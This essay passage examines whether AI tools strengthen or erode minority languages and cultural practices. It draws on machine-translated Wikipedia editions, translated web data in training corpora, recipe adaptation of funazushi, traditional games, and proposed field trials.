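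According to Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), the committee closed the site partly because translation programs had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. But Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, and only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. With so few writers to lose, the case is poor evidence that machines drive writers away. It shows that a record needs people to maintain it, and that machine translation gave them more to maintain.

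Other editions have similar problems. Volunteers on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review that 40 to 60 per cent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also checked the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, and found machine-translated passages in over two thirds of the longer pages. These estimates are rough but high enough to be worrying.

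Bad text might also put off the people an edition needs. Diff's *Wikimania 2026* (2026) warns that errors about Indigenous languages can alienate contributors. It also covers a conference where Michelle Collipal described her work to persuade speakers of Mapudungun, the language of the Mapuche in Chile, to take part. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the Nawat edition, from El Salvador, won official recognition in January 2026, after 16 years as a trial project, because a group organised and trained people. Nawat has far fewer speakers than Greenlandic, so the number of speakers alone does not decide whether an edition survives.

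### Translation with an editor

Machine translation has also helped small Wikipedia editions. Diff reports that the number of articles made with Wikipedia's translation tool in the languages of India grew from under 11,000 to 59,641 in three years, and that editors delete these articles less often than ones written from scratch. The software writes a draft and a person decides what to keep. Kepa Sarasola of the University of the Basque Country said at the same conference that such tools had made it possible to grow Wikipedias in minority languages.

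Checking the drafts takes a lot of work, though. Diff's *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), by the founder of a project that pays translators, reports a test in which translators changed 27 per cent of the AI's text in 119 articles before publication. Of the errors, 5 to 6 per cent altered the meaning. The work took 1,068 hours, about nine hours per article. If Gujarati's 84 active editors each gave five hours a week, they could publish about 47 articles a week at that rate. A program without editors could produce that many in minutes, so the number of editors should determine how quickly articles are published.

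The Seediq, an Indigenous people in the mountains of Taiwan, decided that their Wikipedia would refuse AI-generated text for now because they had too few people to check it. *The First Step Toward Ethical AI Edit* (Diff, 2026) describes a workshop where the chatbot Grok translated a Chinese paragraph into Seediq. Community members could understand the translation, but it mixed features from different dialects. Seediq has four dialect communities under a single language label, and someone who didn't know the dialects could easily have taken the mixture for real Seediq. One demonstration can't show how often Grok makes this mistake, but the decision would be sensible even if the mistake were fairly rare.

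### Does bad text get back into AI?

Developers often train models on Wikipedia, so new models could learn a small language from older models' mistakes. Part of this process is well documented. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) notes that researchers routinely train multilingual models on Wikipedia, and that some small editions contain text that speakers of the language cannot understand. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024) examines articles in the Egyptian Arabic edition that were translated automatically from English using a template.

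The wider web has the same problem. For *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) collected 6.4 billion translated sentences in 90 languages. About 57 per cent of these sentences (not of the whole web) existed in three or more languages. Sentences in eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower on an automatic measure of translation quality than sentences in only two, which suggests that machines had translated them. Sentences in the ten languages with the least data existed in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most.

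The researchers also asked linguists to sort 10,000 of the English sentences by topic. "Conversation and opinion" made up 22.5 per cent of the sentences that existed in two languages and 40.1 per cent of those in eight or more. Much of it came from low-quality articles, such as tips for new boat owners. Food and drink made up 1.7 per cent of the first group and 0.9 per cent of the second, while sports and games made up 3.2 and 2.2 per cent. A model trained on such text in a small language would get a lot of foreign advice and very little about how speakers of that language cook or play.

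But Thompson and colleagues did not train a model on this text to see how much harm it does. Their data come from 2017 to 2020, before chatbots were common, and leave out languages that translation programs did not yet support. Developers can also filter the text, and the researchers suggest using the number of languages a sentence appears in as a test. A sentence that exists in a dozen languages is a good candidate for removal. For the "doom spiral" to reach speakers, bad text would have to survive the filters, make a model noticeably worse, and then lead people to use their language less. The evidence is good for the beginning of that chain and gets weaker at each step.

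### What a recipe leaves out

For a dish, the equivalent of a Wikipedia article is a recipe. In a recipe dataset, the entry for funazushi might contain carp, salt, rice and 365 days. A cook with only this entry would not know which of the lake's carp to buy, how firmly to pack the fish, or how to adjust for an unusually hot summer, when fermentation goes faster. An experienced maker can judge some of this by touch and smell. The entry would also omit when the dish is eaten, such as at a New Year's meal where the family expects it.

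Flavour data can also miss tastes that develop during fermentation. In 2011, Yong-Yeol Ahn and colleagues compared 56,498 recipes by the flavour compounds their ingredients share. They found that Western recipes tend to combine ingredients with many compounds in common and East Asian recipes tend to avoid doing so. But funazushi gets its distinctive sourness from bacteria that turn sugars in the rice into lactic acid, so a list of the compounds in fresh carp, boiled rice and salt would miss it.

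AI can already adapt recipes from one food culture to another. Yong Cao and colleagues tested this in 2024 with pairs of Chinese and English recipes for similar dishes. GPT-4, now an old model, did well at adapting Chinese recipes for English-speaking cooks, but was worse than people at adapting English recipes for Chinese-speaking cooks. A good adaptation has to suit the new cook, which often means replacing ingredients she can't buy and shortening steps she would find too slow.

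An AI adapting funazushi for a cook in Toronto could replace the lake carp with salmon, the year's fermentation with a day in vinegar, and the wooden tub with a jar. Each change helps the cook, but the makers might want to keep the very parts it replaced. The result is pickled salmon with rice, which is a fine dinner and may make the cook curious about the original. But a count of recipes called "funazushi" would rise without anyone learning to make the traditional dish.

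Video, sensors and advice from a patient AI would capture more than a written recipe does. To test how much more, researchers could have 30 beginners make the dish from a recipe, 30 with an AI that can see the tub through a camera, and 30 beside an experienced maker. After a year, experienced makers would taste the results blind. Two years later, the researchers would ask which beginners were still making the dish. The AI might do as well as a teacher on taste but worse on persistence, because a beginner who learned beside a neighbour has someone to share the fish with.

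### Games that need players

Chovqan is a game from Azerbaijan in which two teams of riders use mallets to drive a small ball into a goal. In 2013, UNESCO put it on its list of practices in urgent need of safeguarding. Young people were losing interest and leaving the countryside, and there were too few players, trainers and Karabakh horses. A museum could store the rules and thousands of hours of film, and a studio could use them to make a convincing video game, but people would still need horses to play chovqan itself.

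Software can do more for a board game, because it can be the opponent. UNESCO has also listed togyzqumalaq, a Central Asian game in which players move small balls around a board with two rows of holes. A girl in a town where nobody else knows the game can play against a program. Whether this keeps the game alive depends on whether she goes on to play other people. Practice against the program might make her good enough to enter a tournament, but if she never meets another player, she will have nobody to teach or learn from.

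Chess is the most encouraging example. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and people still play one another in enormous numbers. Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022. Players evidently don't mind that a machine plays better, as long as they can find human opponents of their own strength. But chess already had clubs, federations and schools almost everywhere, while newcomers to a niche game may not find anyone to play.

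Software can also reconstruct the rules of a game without getting anyone to play it. The Digital Ludeme Project, which Cameron Browne led at Maastricht University, modelled about 1,000 traditional games in a program that can play them. For ancient games with incomplete rules, the researchers had the program play possible versions to see which worked well. This is valuable for historians, and somebody may take up one of the games, but until then the program is only an unusually good record.

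### Helpful tools and cheap substitutes

Optimists about AI expect good tools to increase the use of a language. A learner who can search transcripts of native speakers, practise her pronunciation in private and write a letter with a spell checker has fewer reasons to give up or switch to the larger language. As more people learn the language, it becomes more useful to everybody else. The growth of articles in Indian languages is consistent with this view, although it doesn't show that people speak those languages more.

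Pessimists expect AI to take over practitioners' work, such as presenting the news on BBC Alba. If software translates every letter from the council, the council needs fewer people who can write Lower Sorbian. Parents may then see less point in sending a child to lessons. The Greenlandic edition doesn't fit this pattern well, because machines there did work that almost nobody had been doing.

A simple count of hours would not tell the stories apart. Here are three invented weeks for someone learning Lower Sorbian:

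| | Hours with people | Hours with an AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| If the tool helps | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| If the tool replaces people | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Total hours of use rise either way, so a company that reported only that total could always claim success. The main measure would have to be hours with people.

Researchers could decide between the stories by randomly assigning language classes to four groups. One would get an AI that helps learners talk to each other, for example by suggesting a word when somebody is stuck. Another would get an AI that talks to them and makes programmes for them. A third would get as many extra hours with a human teacher as the same money buys. The last would get nothing extra. Its members would still have ordinary chatbots that work best in German, so this group would show the effect of leaving a small language out of AI as well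 as the effect of doing nothing.

Chang recommends studying fluent speakers, people with family ties to the language and complete beginners separately, because a tool may help one group and not another. The study should follow them until the tool's novelty has worn off, preferably for five years rather than one. The researchers would count hours of conversation between people, test everyone without a device, and ask which parents had begun to speak the language to their children. If the first group talked to people more than the last group did, and the second group talked to people less than the last, both stories would be right, but about different tools. If the classes with extra teaching did best of all, a language council would have good reason to spend its money on teachers, even if the AI worked.

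Such a trial would miss some of the damage that pessimists fear, because a few dozen classes can't change how many presenters a broadcaster hires. To measure that damage, researchers would have to track paid jobs that require the language before and after broadcasters and councils adopt AI, in regions that adopt it at different times.

For other cultural forms, the AI needs to be compared with different kinds of support. Ulama players struggle to get rubber balls, so researchers could give some villages an AI coaching app and others balls worth the same amount, then count the matches each group plays two years later.
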